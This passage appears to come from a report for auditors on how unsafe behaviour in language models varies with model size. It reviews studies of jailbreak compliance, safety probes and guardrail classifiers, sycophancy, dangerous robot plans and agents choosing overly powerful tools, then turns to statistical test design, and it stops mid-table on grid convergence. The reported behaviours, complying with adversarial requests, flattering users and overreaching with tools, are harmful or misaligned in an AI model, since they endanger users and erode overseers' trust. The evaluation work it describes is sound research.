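The metric can cause a reversal when it depends on confidence as well as correctness. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 60% on eight questions out of ten and 40% on the other two. A larger model gives it 99% on nine questions and 0.1% on the tenth. With two options per question, accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but the average loss worsens from 0.59 to 0.70 because the larger model is so confident in its one mistake. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that this could contribute to the decline on Prompt Injection, the only winning task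 they scored by loss. A confident mistake is worse than a hesitant one if people rely on the stated probability, but not if the system simply acts on its top choice.

Larger models can also appear worse when an evaluation measures the difference between two scores. McKenzie and colleagues describe a case in which larger coding models wrote more correct programs than smaller ones, even when the prompt contained subtle bugs. But performance improved faster on prompts without bugs, so the gap between the two widened. An auditor who reported only the gap would conclude that the larger models were worse, although they did better on both kinds of prompt.

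### Predicting from small models

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and two colleagues fitted a trend to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it at 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they could not see the trend. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Good settings were rarer in the smaller models. About 8% of random combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million.

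This mainly helps with predicting loss. For task scores, the researchers rely on an earlier finding that models of any size trained on the same data have the same abilities when they have the same loss. If that is right, an auditor could compare a small, long-trained model with a larger one that has reached the same loss. But the largest model in a family usually has the lowest loss, so there is no smaller model to compare it with. Post-training can also change how either model behaves.

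In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on records of other models' training runs to predict task scores directly, without assuming that scores follow a particular formula. Given a new model's scores from the first 20% of its training, the network predicted the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points across 66 tasks. The average error was 3.56 points for a standard S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave it the model's true future loss. The network had learned only from models with up to 1 billion parameters, but the test models had up to 12 billion.

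The method needs scores from the start of the larger model's own training, so a developer could use such a forecast partway through training, but an auditor who has only a finished small model could not. A low average error is also weak evidence that the method predicts rare reversals. If the network missed a 20-point drop on one task out of 66, its average error would rise by only 0.3 points.

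## Whether unsafe behaviour rises or falls with size

The tasks that show inverse scaling mostly test whether a model gets an answer right. Auditors also want to know how often a model helps with a harmful request, misses a danger or flatters a user, and researchers have measured all of these at several model sizes. Compliance with harmful requests usually falls as models grow, while robot plans that are workable but dangerous become more common. Flattery has both risen and fallen with size within a single brand of models.

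A comparison can establish more when it covers more model sizes. Two results show which model did worse, but not where the trend changes direction. If the middle one of three models does worst, unsafe behaviour peaks somewhere between the smallest and the largest, but this alone is weak evidence. If scores were unrelated to size, three models would still show a reversal two times in three, because only two of their six possible orders rise or fall steadily. With seven models, a steady rise or fall would occur by chance only about once in 2,500 times.

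### Refusing harmful requests

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, gave 400 harmful requests to three sizes of Meta's Llama and three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, then repeated them in an adversarial form. An automated judge decided whether each reply did what the request asked. Some replies, mostly from the smallest models, were neither a clear refusal nor clear help. The last column subtracts them all, which is Pal's strictest check on the judge.

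| Model | Complied, plain requests | Complied, adversarial requests | Adversarial, minus unclear replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 11.2% |

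Compliance falls steeply with size in both families. An auditor who allowed at most 5% compliance on plain requests would pass the largest model in each family and fail the other four. If the auditor tested only the largest model in either family and assumed the two smaller ones would also pass, they would be wrong about both.

The cause is less certain. Pal ran the four smaller models locally in a compressed form and the two largest through a hosted service. In the last column, the two smaller Qwen models are almost level, so nearly all of the fall comes between the middle and largest models, where the hosting also changed. The Llama models also change release at that step. Pal acknowledges that running one model both ways would be the decisive control, but did not do this.

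Parameter count is also a poor guide to unsafe behaviour across developers. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, complied with 4.8% of the plain requests, less than half the rate of the 3-billion Llama model. Mixtral, with 47 billion, complied with 6.0%. The earlier findings that Pal cites are mixed too. HarmBench, which introduced a standard set of harmful requests, found no link between size and robustness within model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Among models distilled from DeepSeek, the success rate of one kind of attack rose with size, from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion.

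A larger survey partly separates the effect of size from that of newer training. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. They counted a violation whenever another language model classified the response as breaking a principle of medical ethics. Among the 46 models with openly available weights, which ranged from 0.6 billion to 685 billion parameters, larger models tended to commit fewer violations, but the correlation was weak (a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that violations always fell as size rose).

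Newer models also had lower violation rates, so Nakao and Takemoto fitted size and release date together. A model one standard deviation larger on a logarithmic scale had a violation rate 10.5 percentage points lower at the same release date, and a model one standard deviation newer had a rate 13.0 points lower at the same size. Size therefore seems to matter in its own right, although release date is only a rough stand-in for how a developer trained a model. The fit also uses one straight line for several model families, so it cannot show a peak within any of them. All 17 Llama models had violation rates above 60%, including those with 70 billion parameters.

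Nakao and Takemoto also found that the same kind of extra training can raise the violation rate at one model size and lower it at another. Google's MedGemma models are versions of its Gemma models fine-tuned for medicine. The 4-billion-parameter version had a higher violation rate than the general model it came from, while the 27-billion-parameter version had a lower one. An auditor who tested only the larger version would have concluded that the medical training was harmless or even helpful.

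### Recognising harm

Safety probes show the steadiest improvement with model size. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process text, and flags unsafe content. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 models from five families to detect content such as false statements, harmful requests and breaches of a content policy. They measured a probe's error as the chance that it ranks a random harmless example as more suspicious than a random harmful one, so an error of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

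On false statements, with a million labelled training examples, the error fell from 0.18 for the 0.5-billion Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 for the 72-billion one. The seven sizes followed the curve

$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of size cuts the error by about 14%. No model was more than 0.012 from the curve, so if any of the tested sizes sits on a bump, the bump is small. Wu and Wei found curves of the same form in the other four families, and in Qwen2.5 on all six of their tasks. The evidence is thinner for OLMo-3, which contributed only two sizes, because a curve with two adjustable constants fits any two points exactly.

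The number of labelled examples, $D$, matters as well:

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\frac{3400}{3400 + D\sqrt{N}}.$$

By this formula, a probe trained on 1,000 examples for the 72-billion-parameter model has an error of about 0.19, slightly worse than the 0.18 of a probe trained on a million examples for the 0.5-billion-parameter model. A developer who collects fewer labels for the larger model could therefore see a reversal caused entirely by the difference in the number of labels.

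Wu and Wei also tested whether results from smaller models predict the error of the next model up. Curves fitted to at least three smaller members of a family gave predictions within 0.02 of the true error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. That is useful for planning, but a miss of 0.02 is large when the true error is near 0.06. Auditors also can't rely on a curve from another developer's models, because the error reduction per doubling varies between families, from 7% in Ministral-3 to 24% in Qwen3.5. The result concerns how easily a monitor can detect a problem, not how often the model causes one, and it comes from base models, which have had no post-training.

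Results are less consistent for separate classifiers, which screen prompts before they reach the main model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten classifiers on 1,445 prompts, 935 harmful and 510 harmless. In Meta's LlamaGuard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma, the smaller classifier had the higher overall accuracy. In IBM's Granite Guardian, the larger one did, with 81.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 55.5% for the 5-billion-parameter model, though the larger model is also a later version. The table shows results for LlamaGuard 3 and ShieldGemma, including their accuracy on 145 prompts that Young wrote for the test, nearly all of them harmful.

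| Classifier | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts allowed | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 3, 1 billion | 57.6% | 64.1% | 59.9% | 51.0% |
| LlamaGuard 3, 8 billion | 21.8% | 97.3% | 48.4% | 24.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 44.9% | 94.3% | 62.4% | 27.6% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 32.2% | 95.9% | 54.7% | 29.7% |

The smaller LlamaGuard catches far more harmful prompts than the 8-billion-parameter model, but it also blocks more than a third of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy is higher on the tested mix of prompts, but the larger model would be more accurate if fewer than about 48% of prompts were harmful, as one would expect among ordinary users. The two models may differ mainly in how readily they label a prompt unsafe.

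This explanation fits ShieldGemma's reversal less well, because its two sizes treat harmless prompts almost alike. But the reversal disappears on the new prompts, where the difference between the two sizes is within the margin of error. Young suggests that small classifiers may generalize better because they memorize less. The LlamaGuard figures fit that suggestion, but the smaller ShieldGemma model lost more accuracy on the new prompts than the larger one. Its overall accuracy also ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the wording of the instructions around each prompt, a much wider spread than the gap between the two sizes.

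In *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification*, Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro (2025) asked Llama models of 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters to sort unsafe posts about mental health into categories of harm. With a few solved examples in the prompt, the models recognized 0%, 90%, 64% and 86% of the posts about violence and hate, respectively. The error rate therefore falls from 1 to 3 billion parameters, rises at 8 billion and falls again at 70 billion. Each figure is an average of five runs of 100 posts, and the researchers conclude that the rise at 8 billion is not noise.

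The experiment gives no evidence that double descent caused the drop in accuracy, though the pattern resembles it. Without the solved examples, accuracy rose with model size, from 0% to 40%, 42% and 74%. Accuracy also rose at every step when averaged over the three categories with the most data. The researchers chose a single family to isolate the effect of size, but the models come from three Llama releases, and the drop coincides with a change of release. The two smallest models are from Llama 3.2, the 8-billion-parameter model is from 3.1 and the largest is from 3.3.

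The average can also mislead. In the same tests, the 1-billion-parameter model recognized every post about suicide and self-harm but none about violence or drugs, as a model would if it gave the same answer to every post. An auditor who checked only the suicide and self-harm posts would have ranked this model, the smallest, first.

### Flattery, dangerous plans and overreach

A model can also cause harm without being asked to. *The Granularity Gap* scored 8,830 responses from eight Gemini variants to 350 prompts that invited flattery or false agreement, from 1 to 5, with 5 the most sycophantic. In generation 2.5, Pro averaged 1.94 and the cheaper Flash 1.71. The order reversed in generation 3.0, where the two Pro variants averaged 1.46 and Flash 1.53.

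The second gap is too small to support a strong conclusion. The judge was Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which was also one of the eight models tested and received the lowest score. On 73 responses that people also rated, its severity scores correlated only weakly with theirs (0.23), and the raters were the author and his acquaintances, three of them family members. Pro did not improve on Flash in every condition. When users demanded praise and the models had no special instructions, the larger Pro variants flattered more, scoring 3.19 and 3.29 against 2.64 for Flash.

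Generation 2.5 had a third tier, Flash-Lite. On the same demands for praise, the middle tier, Flash, did best, scoring 3.66 against 3.88 for Flash-Lite and 4.15 for Pro. The interval for all eight models together suggests a margin of error of roughly 0.4 for each score, so this change of direction could be chance. A short instruction to put truth before agreement had a much larger effect than the choice of tier. It cut the average score across all models from 2.21 to 1.16, a drop more than four times the gap between 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash. An auditor who tests one tier with such an instruction therefore learns little about another tier that a customer will use without it.

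In robot planning, safety improves with size but more slowly than ability. Zhang and colleagues fitted linear trends to the results of 18 open models, with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 1,044 tasks. For each tenfold increase in size, the share of tasks with workable plans rose by 26.8 percentage points, the share with plans that were both workable and safe by 12.0, and the share with plans that avoided the danger, workable or not, by 4.5. The share with workable but dangerous plans therefore rose by 14.8 points.

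By that trend, a model with 671 billion parameters would score about 11 points higher on danger avoidance than one with 3 billion. Three commercial models that reason before answering scored between 71% and 81%, while no open model exceeded 57%. The sizes of those three models are secret, so size may have contributed, but other commercial models and open models that reason stayed within the lower range. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the higher scores came from combining reasoning with particular training.

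For AI agents, which act through software tools, whether unsafe behaviour rises or falls with model size can depend on the scoring. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents choose more powerful tools than a task needs. On 1,543 requests, GPT-5.4-mini did so 58.8% of the time and the larger GPT-5.4 did so 43.8% of the time. But GPT-5.4 returned an empty or unusable answer to 22.8% of requests, compared with 0.5% for the mini model. If those answers count as failures, the mini model does better, with a failure rate of 59.3% against 66.6%. Among the requests on which each model acted, the mini model chose overly powerful tools 59% of the time and GPT-5.4 57%, so most of GPT-5.4's apparent advantage came from requests on which it did not act.

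### Size or training

Researchers can attribute a difference to size only if the models differ in little else. The table shows how closely each comparison meets that condition and whether it covers enough sizes within a family to reveal a peak.

| Source | Sizes compared | Could it reveal a peak? | What else changed, or limits the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal | Three in each of two families | Yes, roughly | Compression and hosting; Llama release |
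| Nakao and Takemoto | 46 models in one trend | No | Developer and training; release date allowed for |
| Wu and Wei | Seven in one family, two to four in four others | Yes, in most families | Base models only |
| Young | Two in each of three families | No | Readiness to say "unsafe"; two versions of Granite Guardian |
| Pinzuti and colleagues | Four | Yes | Three Llama releases |
| *The Granularity Gap* | Two or three tiers per generation | Only in generation 2.5 | Unknown sizes and training; a judge from the same family |
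| Zhang and colleagues | 18 models in one trend | No | Developer and training |
| Li and colleagues | Two related models | No | Unknown sizes; unusable answers |

The probe results come closest to isolating the effect of size, because they cover the most sizes in one family and post-training cannot have shaped them. The growth in planning ability is also probably an effect of size, because it is large and skills usually grow with size. Two independent studies, one of which adjusts for release date, support the finding that larger models comply less with harmful requests, but the steepness of this fall in Llama and Qwen may partly reflect how Pal ran the models.

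Flattery looks more like a product of training than of size, since the larger Gemini tier was clearly worse than the smaller one in one generation and about level with it in the next. Training can also outweigh size when a model classifies harm. Pinzuti and colleagues fine-tuned their 1-billion-parameter model on posts of the same kind, and its accuracy on violence and hate rose from 0% to 99%, higher than the 70-billion-parameter model had reached with solved examples alone. Every comparison in the table used a single trained copy of each model, so ordinary variation between training runs could account for some of the smaller gaps.

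### What to expect of an untested family member

An auditor who has tested only the largest model in a family should expect the smaller ones to comply more often with plain harmful requests. In the two families Pal studied, the smallest model complied about five to seven times as often as the largest. Dangerous skills follow the opposite pattern, so a small model that satisfies the Code's benchmark comparison may still be the one that refuses least. A pass on a small model gives some reason to expect a pass on a larger one, but this inference failed under attack for the models distilled from DeepSeek.

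For dangers that require skill as well as carelessness, such as a robot plan that works and hurts someone, a pass on a small model is poor evidence about a larger one. The small model may have passed because its plans did not work. An auditor should look separately at how often a model avoids danger and how often its plans are workable, since a larger model in the same family is likely to avoid danger only a little more often but may produce workable plans many times more often.

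Flattery and overreach do not reliably rise or fall with model size. So an auditor has to test the model itself, with the instructions it will have in use, and decide beforehand whether an empty answer counts as a failure.

A model between two tested sizes will usually score somewhere between them if all three had the same training. The Llama classifiers did not all have the same training, and the 8-billion model missed 36% of the violence and hate posts. An auditor who had tested the 3-billion and 70-billion models and drawn a straight line between their results would have expected it to miss about 11%. Testing the 8-billion model once on 100 posts would almost certainly have revealed the problem.

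## How to measure a curve across sizes

Most of the comparisons so far used models that developers had trained for other purposes, with one copy of each and wide gaps between sizes. A series of models planned to test whether a rate changes direction can provide better evidence. Planning the series requires choosing a horizontal axis, a training recipe, the model sizes, the number of prompts and the number of training runs, and deciding how large a reversal must be to count as real.

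### The question and the horizontal axis

Suppose a developer wants to know whether any model in a planned family gives unsafe answers more than 5% of the time. Before testing, the developer should write down the behaviour, the prompts, the limit, the range of sizes and the smallest reversal in the curve that would change a decision. Otherwise the developer could try several measures and report whichever looks smooth.

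Parameter count is usually the right axis, because it is the measure of size that distinguishes one product from the next. Researchers count parameters in different ways, for instance with or without the table that turns tokens into numbers, but the choice matters little. *Small-Scale Experiments* tried six counts, and each gave a reasonable trend. Training compute is a better axis when some models were trained on far more text than others, since two models with the same parameter count can then behave very differently.

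Prediction loss is a riskier choice, since equal loss suggests equal ability only among models with the same pre-training data. Two models with the same average loss can also make different kinds of mistakes, as Hu and colleagues point out. Their forecasts of task scores improved when they used the loss on each token instead of the average.

### One recipe for every size

Holding the recipe constant could mean using identical settings at every size or tuning every size equally well. These give different curves, because a learning rate that suits a large model may work badly for a small one. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, tuning the settings separately for each combination of model size and data halved the trend's prediction error, and lowering the learning rate during training cut it by 98%. Most of the tuning can be done at small sizes. If data grow in proportion to parameters, one run at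 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million.

Equal tuning at every size is best for a scientist who wants to isolate the effect of size, but an auditor should copy the developer's rule for choosing settings. If the developer will apply one weight decay to the whole family, models tuned carefully at each size might not show a peak that the released models will have.

Commercial families are a weak substitute for a controlled series. Developers often keep the sizes secret, space them widely, train the models on different data, distil some from others and release only one model at each size. If the middle model does worst, the cause could be its size, its post-training or an unlucky training run, and its score alone can't show which. Public series such as DataDecide and Pythia avoid many of these problems. Hu and colleagues used DataDecide models at six sizes from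 90 million to 1 billion parameters, with three training runs available for each recipe, and Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. But these models are small, and they have had no safety training, which researchers must add themselves.

A controlled series can show that size alone is enough to cause a reversal, but not that a particular company's 8-billion-parameter model is safe, because that model was trained with a different recipe. For a release decision, the auditor still needs results from the commercial models.

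### Choosing the sizes

Let $w$ be the factor in size that a peak spans, meaning the range over which the unsafe-answer rate is above the limit. Let $r$ be the factor between neighbouring tested sizes. If the peak is equally likely to be anywhere on a logarithmic scale within the tested range, the chance that every test misses it is

$$P(\text{miss}) = 1 - \frac{\log w}{\log r} \quad \text{for } w < r,$$

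and zero otherwise.

| Factor between sizes | Models needed, 1 to 100 billion | Miss a peak spanning a factor of 3 | Miss a factor of 2 | Miss a factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 52% | 70% | 82% |
| 5 | 4 | 32% | 57% | 75% |
| 3 | 6 | 0% | 37% | 63% |
| 2 | 8 | 0% | 0% | 42% |

If an auditor tests models ten times apart in size, they are slightly more likely to miss a peak that spans a threefold range of sizes than to find it. If the sizes are at most three times apart, they cannot miss it. Covering 1 to 100 billion parameters at that spacing takes six models, for example at 1, 2.5, 6.3, 16, 40 and 100 billion. Pal's 3-billion and 70-billion Llama models differ in size by a factor of 23, and by the same formula, a peak of that width would go unnoticed in the gap between them about 65% of the time.

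One tested model inside the peak may not be enough, because a model near the peak's edge may exceed the limit by so little that noise hides the failure. To guarantee that two tested models fall inside a peak spanning a threefold range of sizes, neighboring sizes can be no more than 1.7 times apart, which takes ten models over the same range.

*Small-Scale Experiments* gives the opposite advice, that a few well-separated sizes are more informative than many close together. That is sound for estimating the slope of a curve whose shape is already known, but an auditor looking for a peak doesn't know the shape. A sensible compromise is to start with evenly spaced sizes and add more where training error approaches zero or neighbouring results differ sharply. The starting sizes still have to be close enough together to show signs of a peak, because an auditor who sees a smooth curve has no reason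 to add more.

### How many prompts

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a measured rate, which is roughly how far it typically falls from the true one. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent prompts, and for the gap between models A and B, the formulas are

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}.$$

If models of two sizes have rates of 5% and 8%, testing each on 1,000 prompts gives the gap a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. The gap is then about 2.7 standard errors, above the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance. With 200 prompts per model, the gap is only 1.2 standard errors, which could easily happen by chance. An 80% chance of detecting the gap requires about 1,060 prompts per model.

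Using the same prompts for both models reduces the standard error of the gap between them, because the same prompts tend to be difficult for both. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the paired version of Miller's formula puts the gap at 1.7 standard errors instead of 1.2, with the same 200 prompts.

The prompts are often not fully independent. Suppose testers write ten versions of each of 100 requests, and a model responds to all ten versions the same way. The 1,000 prompts then give only as much information as 100, and the gap falls from 2.7 standard errors to 0.9. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Its remedy is to resample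 whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when estimating the error.

Testers can also ask each question several times. In Miller's example, where questions are spread evenly from easy to hard, asking each one four times halves the variance. Repeats can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the noise from the choice of questions remains. He advises against lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are) just to reduce noise, since that changes the behaviour under test.

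### How many training runs

More prompts cannot remove the variation between training runs. Two runs of the same recipe can differ in their initial random weights and data order, so they produce models with different true rates. If those rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, a 3-point gap between two sizes is only 1.1 standard errors with one run per size, even with unlimited prompts. With five runs per size, the same gap is 2.4 standard errors.

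The table combines both kinds of noise for true average rates of 5% and 8%, with fresh prompts for every model.

| Runs per size | Prompts per run | Gap in standard errors, sampling noise only | Gap, with training variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 8.6 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 6.1 | 2.2 |

An auditor who ignores training variation would be almost certain of the result in the third row, even though another pair of runs could easily reverse it. Spreading 1,000 prompts over five runs is far better than using them all on one. Even the last row falls slightly short of the threshold, which rises from about 2 standard errors to 2.3 because the auditor has to estimate the variation from only five runs per size.

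Real variation may be larger than 2 points. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used 1-billion-parameter models from DataDecide with 25 different sets of training data. For each set they took three pre-training runs and made two safety-trained models from each run, changing only the order of the safety-training examples. They tested all 150 models on about 3,200 adversarial prompts, with 20 answers to each.

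Estimating the average compliance rate for a set of training data from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 points. Using three pre-training runs reduced this to 1.99. Comparing two sets of training data with one model from each reversed the order of their full averages 23.4% of the time. If two model sizes varied this much, a 3-point gap would need eleven runs per size to reach 2 standard errors.

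That figure probably overstates the problem for a model that rarely complies. These models complied with about half of the prompts, as counted by the automated judge, and rates near 5% have less room to vary. The study also compared training data rather than sizes, so it shows how unreliable a single model can be but not whether a curve rises or falls with size.

Repeating only the safety training takes less compute, but it misses most of the variation. The choice of data accounted for 49% of the variance in compliance rates, the pre-training run for 32% and the repeat of safety training for 19%, although the ranges around these estimates are wide. Fixing the random seed doesn't make pre-training repeatable. Chang and colleagues pre-trained one model twice more from its original seed, and the new models failed on the same prompts as the original only slightly more often than if the seed had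 been different. Tiny differences in how the chips carried out the calculations had made the runs diverge.

Repeat runs take much more compute at larger sizes. Chang and colleagues cite another group's ten runs at 7 billion parameters, each of which took about 15,000 hours of A100 chip time. A developer may therefore repeat runs only at the smaller sizes and assume that the largest model varies by a similar amount. That assumption also extrapolates across sizes, so the error bar on the largest model is less certain than the others.

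### The same test for every model

The prompts, instructions, temperature, length limit and scoring rule should be the same for every model in the series. The models should also run at the same numerical precision and on the same software, which Pal's Llama and Qwen models did not.

Even if the same automated judge is used for every model size, it may make more errors at some sizes than at others, which could create a false peak in the curve or hide a real one. In Chang and colleagues' study, the average compliance rate was 52.8% based on the automated judge's labels, but 27.8% after correcting for errors that people found in those labels. People should therefore label a sample of answers from every size, without knowing which model wrote them.

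A test set built from one model's failures will also exaggerate that model's failure rate compared with other models. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that each model failed on most often and found that a model from another pre-training run on the same data failed on them about 7% less often. An auditor who collected prompts by attacking the 3-billion-parameter model could see a small peak at that size for this reason alone.

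### Testing for a reversal

Suppose an auditor tests one copy of each of the six models on 1,000 prompts and finds rates of 6%, 5%, 4%, 7%, 3% and 2%, from smallest to largest. The rate appears to peak at the fourth model. The auditor can check this by comparing two fits.

The monotonic fit is the curve that comes closest to the data without ever rising. Here it gives the second, third and fourth models the same rate, 5.3%, and keeps the measured rates of the others. The free fit uses the measured rate of every model, so its squared distances from the data sum to zero, compared with 4.7 for the monotonic fit. The free fit can never be worse, so the auditor has to work out how often chance would produce a difference of 4.7.

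The auditor can answer this with a bootstrap. They assume the monotonic curve is true, simulate thousands of families with realistic noise, fit both curves to each, and count how often the difference is at least as large as the one observed. With sampling noise alone, this happens in roughly one family in 100, which is good evidence of a reversal. Adding a 2-point standard deviation between training runs raises that to more than a third, and the evidence disappears. If the auditor has repeated runs, they can resample those runs and whole questions instead of assuming a noise level.

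The simulation repeats the search for a peak, so it accounts for the auditor having picked out the fourth model after seeing the results, but it doesn't account for a search across many tasks. If an auditor checks 50 independent tasks with no real reversals, at a 5% false-positive rate each, the chance of finding at least one false reversal is about 92%.

Two standard corrections deal with this. Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm by requiring the smallest of the 50 p-values to be below 0.05/50, the next below 0.05/49 and so on. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reversals reported. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies either correction to every comparison, not only those the user chooses to report.

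These corrections protect against false alarms, but a missed peak is usually the greater risk in a safety audit. With one run per size and the noise above, the 95% margin on the gap between neighbouring models is about 5.9 points, so a test for a significant reversal could easily miss a rise of 3 points. To clear an untested size, the auditor needs an equivalence test, which requires evidence that any rise is smaller than a bound set in advance. If the bound is 2 points, this takes at least seven runs per size, even when the measured rise is zero.

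### What a fitted curve can and cannot predict

A formula fitted to the whole series can smooth out noise and estimate rates between the tested sizes. Most older scaling formulas are monotonic, so they cannot represent a peak however many models the auditor tests. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more flexible one:

$$y = a + \frac{b}{x^{c_0}}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\big[1 + (x/d_i)^{1/f_i}\big]^{c_i f_i}}.$$

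Here $y$ is the error and $x$ is the size. With the floor $a$ subtracted, the curve is a series of nearly straight segments on logarithmic axes. Each of the $n$ breaks between segments has a position $d_i$, a change of slope $c_i$ and a width $f_i$, where a small $f_i$ means a sharp turn.

Double descent needs two breaks. With $c_0 = 0.3$, the error above the floor halves for every tenfold increase in size. After a first break with $c_1 = -0.8$, it triples for every tenfold increase, and after a second with $c_2 = 0.8$, it falls at the original rate again. Caballero and colleagues fitted curves of this kind to Nakkiran and colleagues' results for translation transformers.

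They also found that the formula gave the best predictions beyond the fitted data on 69% of vision tasks and 75% of language tasks in a standard collection. However, those results came from varying the amount of training data, and the researchers found that results differ more between runs when model size varies. In one set of results with eight model sizes, fitting the formula to seven was enough to predict the largest for some tasks, but many others would have needed considerably more. A curve with two breaks has nine unknown constants, so the six models in the example above are too few to determine it.

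More data from small models would not reveal a sharp turn ahead. If the first break in the formula has a width of 0.1, then at half the size where it occurs, the error above the floor differs from the old trend by less than 0.01%, which no realistic test could detect. At twice the break size, it is 74% higher than the trend, which could turn a pass into a failure. A gradual break gives more warning. With a width of 1, the error above the floor is already 38% higher than the old trend at half the break size.

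Caballero and colleagues ran into this limit when they trained a small transformer to add four-digit numbers. Its error began to fall much faster at about 415 training examples, but they could predict the rest of the curve only by including runs with at least 720. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed data from 415 examples, almost exactly where the break occurred.

Better error bars don't remove the problem if the method assumes that the curve won't turn. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on artificial curves, including some with double descent, to predict a range of likely outcomes. They considered unexpected future breaks too hard to predict, so they never trained it to predict that a falling curve would start to rise. The range it predicts could therefore be narrow just before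 a peak. They did train it to expect rising curves to eventually fall, which may be reasonable for test error but has much less support for unsafe behaviour.

Even when a curve has no turn, predictions become less reliable further from the data. *Small-Scale Experiments* compared trends fitted to separate samples of training runs at 4 to 34 million parameters. The trends agreed near those sizes but gave very different estimates of the error an extremely large model would still have. Predictions are even less reliable when the curve was fitted to a different model family. Hu and colleagues found that two standard formulas, one of them a broken power law, had about four times as much error on model families with different data, sizes and designs as on new runs of the models used to fit them.

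An auditor who extrapolates should record each prediction before measuring the larger model, as Wu and Wei did for their safety classifiers. This stops the auditor from adjusting the formula after seeing the result, although one successful prediction is weak evidence that the formula will hold at the next size up.

### When only one model is available

An auditor with only one model cannot measure a curve across sizes. A published trend is a poor substitute, because only 39% of the tasks Lourie and colleagues examined followed a simple trend. The auditor can still measure the one model's rate well and limit the verdict to that model. *A Calibrated Instrument* recommends running the test on two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. If the test often reports a difference, its error bars are too small.

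The developer may also have evidence that requires no extra training. This can include the training error at each stage, results from prototypes of other sizes, and copies of the model saved at different points in training. If the unsafe-answer rate rises and then falls as training continues, the model may have crossed an interpolation threshold, and a model of another size given the same training could have stopped near the peak.

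The auditor should also check that the developer will release the exact model tested. If the developer repeats the pre-training before release, even with the same size, data and settings, the result is a different model. Given the variation that Chang and colleagues measured, two such models would typically differ by several points, so the new one needs its own test.

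## What numerical and physical testing do about scale

Engineers were applying results from one scale to another long before neural networks existed. Airflow simulations can only include limited detail, and wind tunnel tests often use a small model of the real object. Engineers in both fields have developed checks that an auditor could borrow. In an early example of what can go wrong, two wind tunnel laboratories measured the drag on a sphere and got answers that differed by a factor of two.

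### Refining the grid

Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) is the computer simulation of moving air or liquid. A CFD program divides space into a grid of cells and solves an approximate version of the equations of motion in each one. The approximation causes a discretization error, which should shrink as the cells get smaller. Engineers usually don't know the exact answer, so they solve the same problem on a coarse, a medium and a fine grid and check whether the answer changes less with each refinement.

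Journal of Fluids Engineering's *Editorial Policy Statement on the Control of Numerical Accuracy* makes such checks a condition of publication. "Reasonable agreement" with an experiment is not enough to justify a result from a single grid, especially if the simulation has adjustable parameters. The journal recommends using three grids and preferably changing the spacing by a factor of more than 1.3 each time, a threshold based on experience rather than derivation.

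Let $\phi_1$, $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$ be the results on the fine, medium and coarse grids. Eça and Hoekstra (2006), in *Discretization Uncertainty Estimation based on a Least Squares version of the Grid Convergence Index*, classify them by the convergence ratio, which divides the fine-to-medium change by the medium-to-coarse change:

$$R = \frac{\phi_2 - \phi_1}{\phi_3 - \phi_2}.$$

The table shows the four possible patterns, using invented results.

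| Coarse, medium, fine | Ratio $R$ | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.90, 0.94 | 0.4 | Monotonic convergence |
| 0.80, 0.90, 0.85 | −0.5 | Oscillatory convergence |
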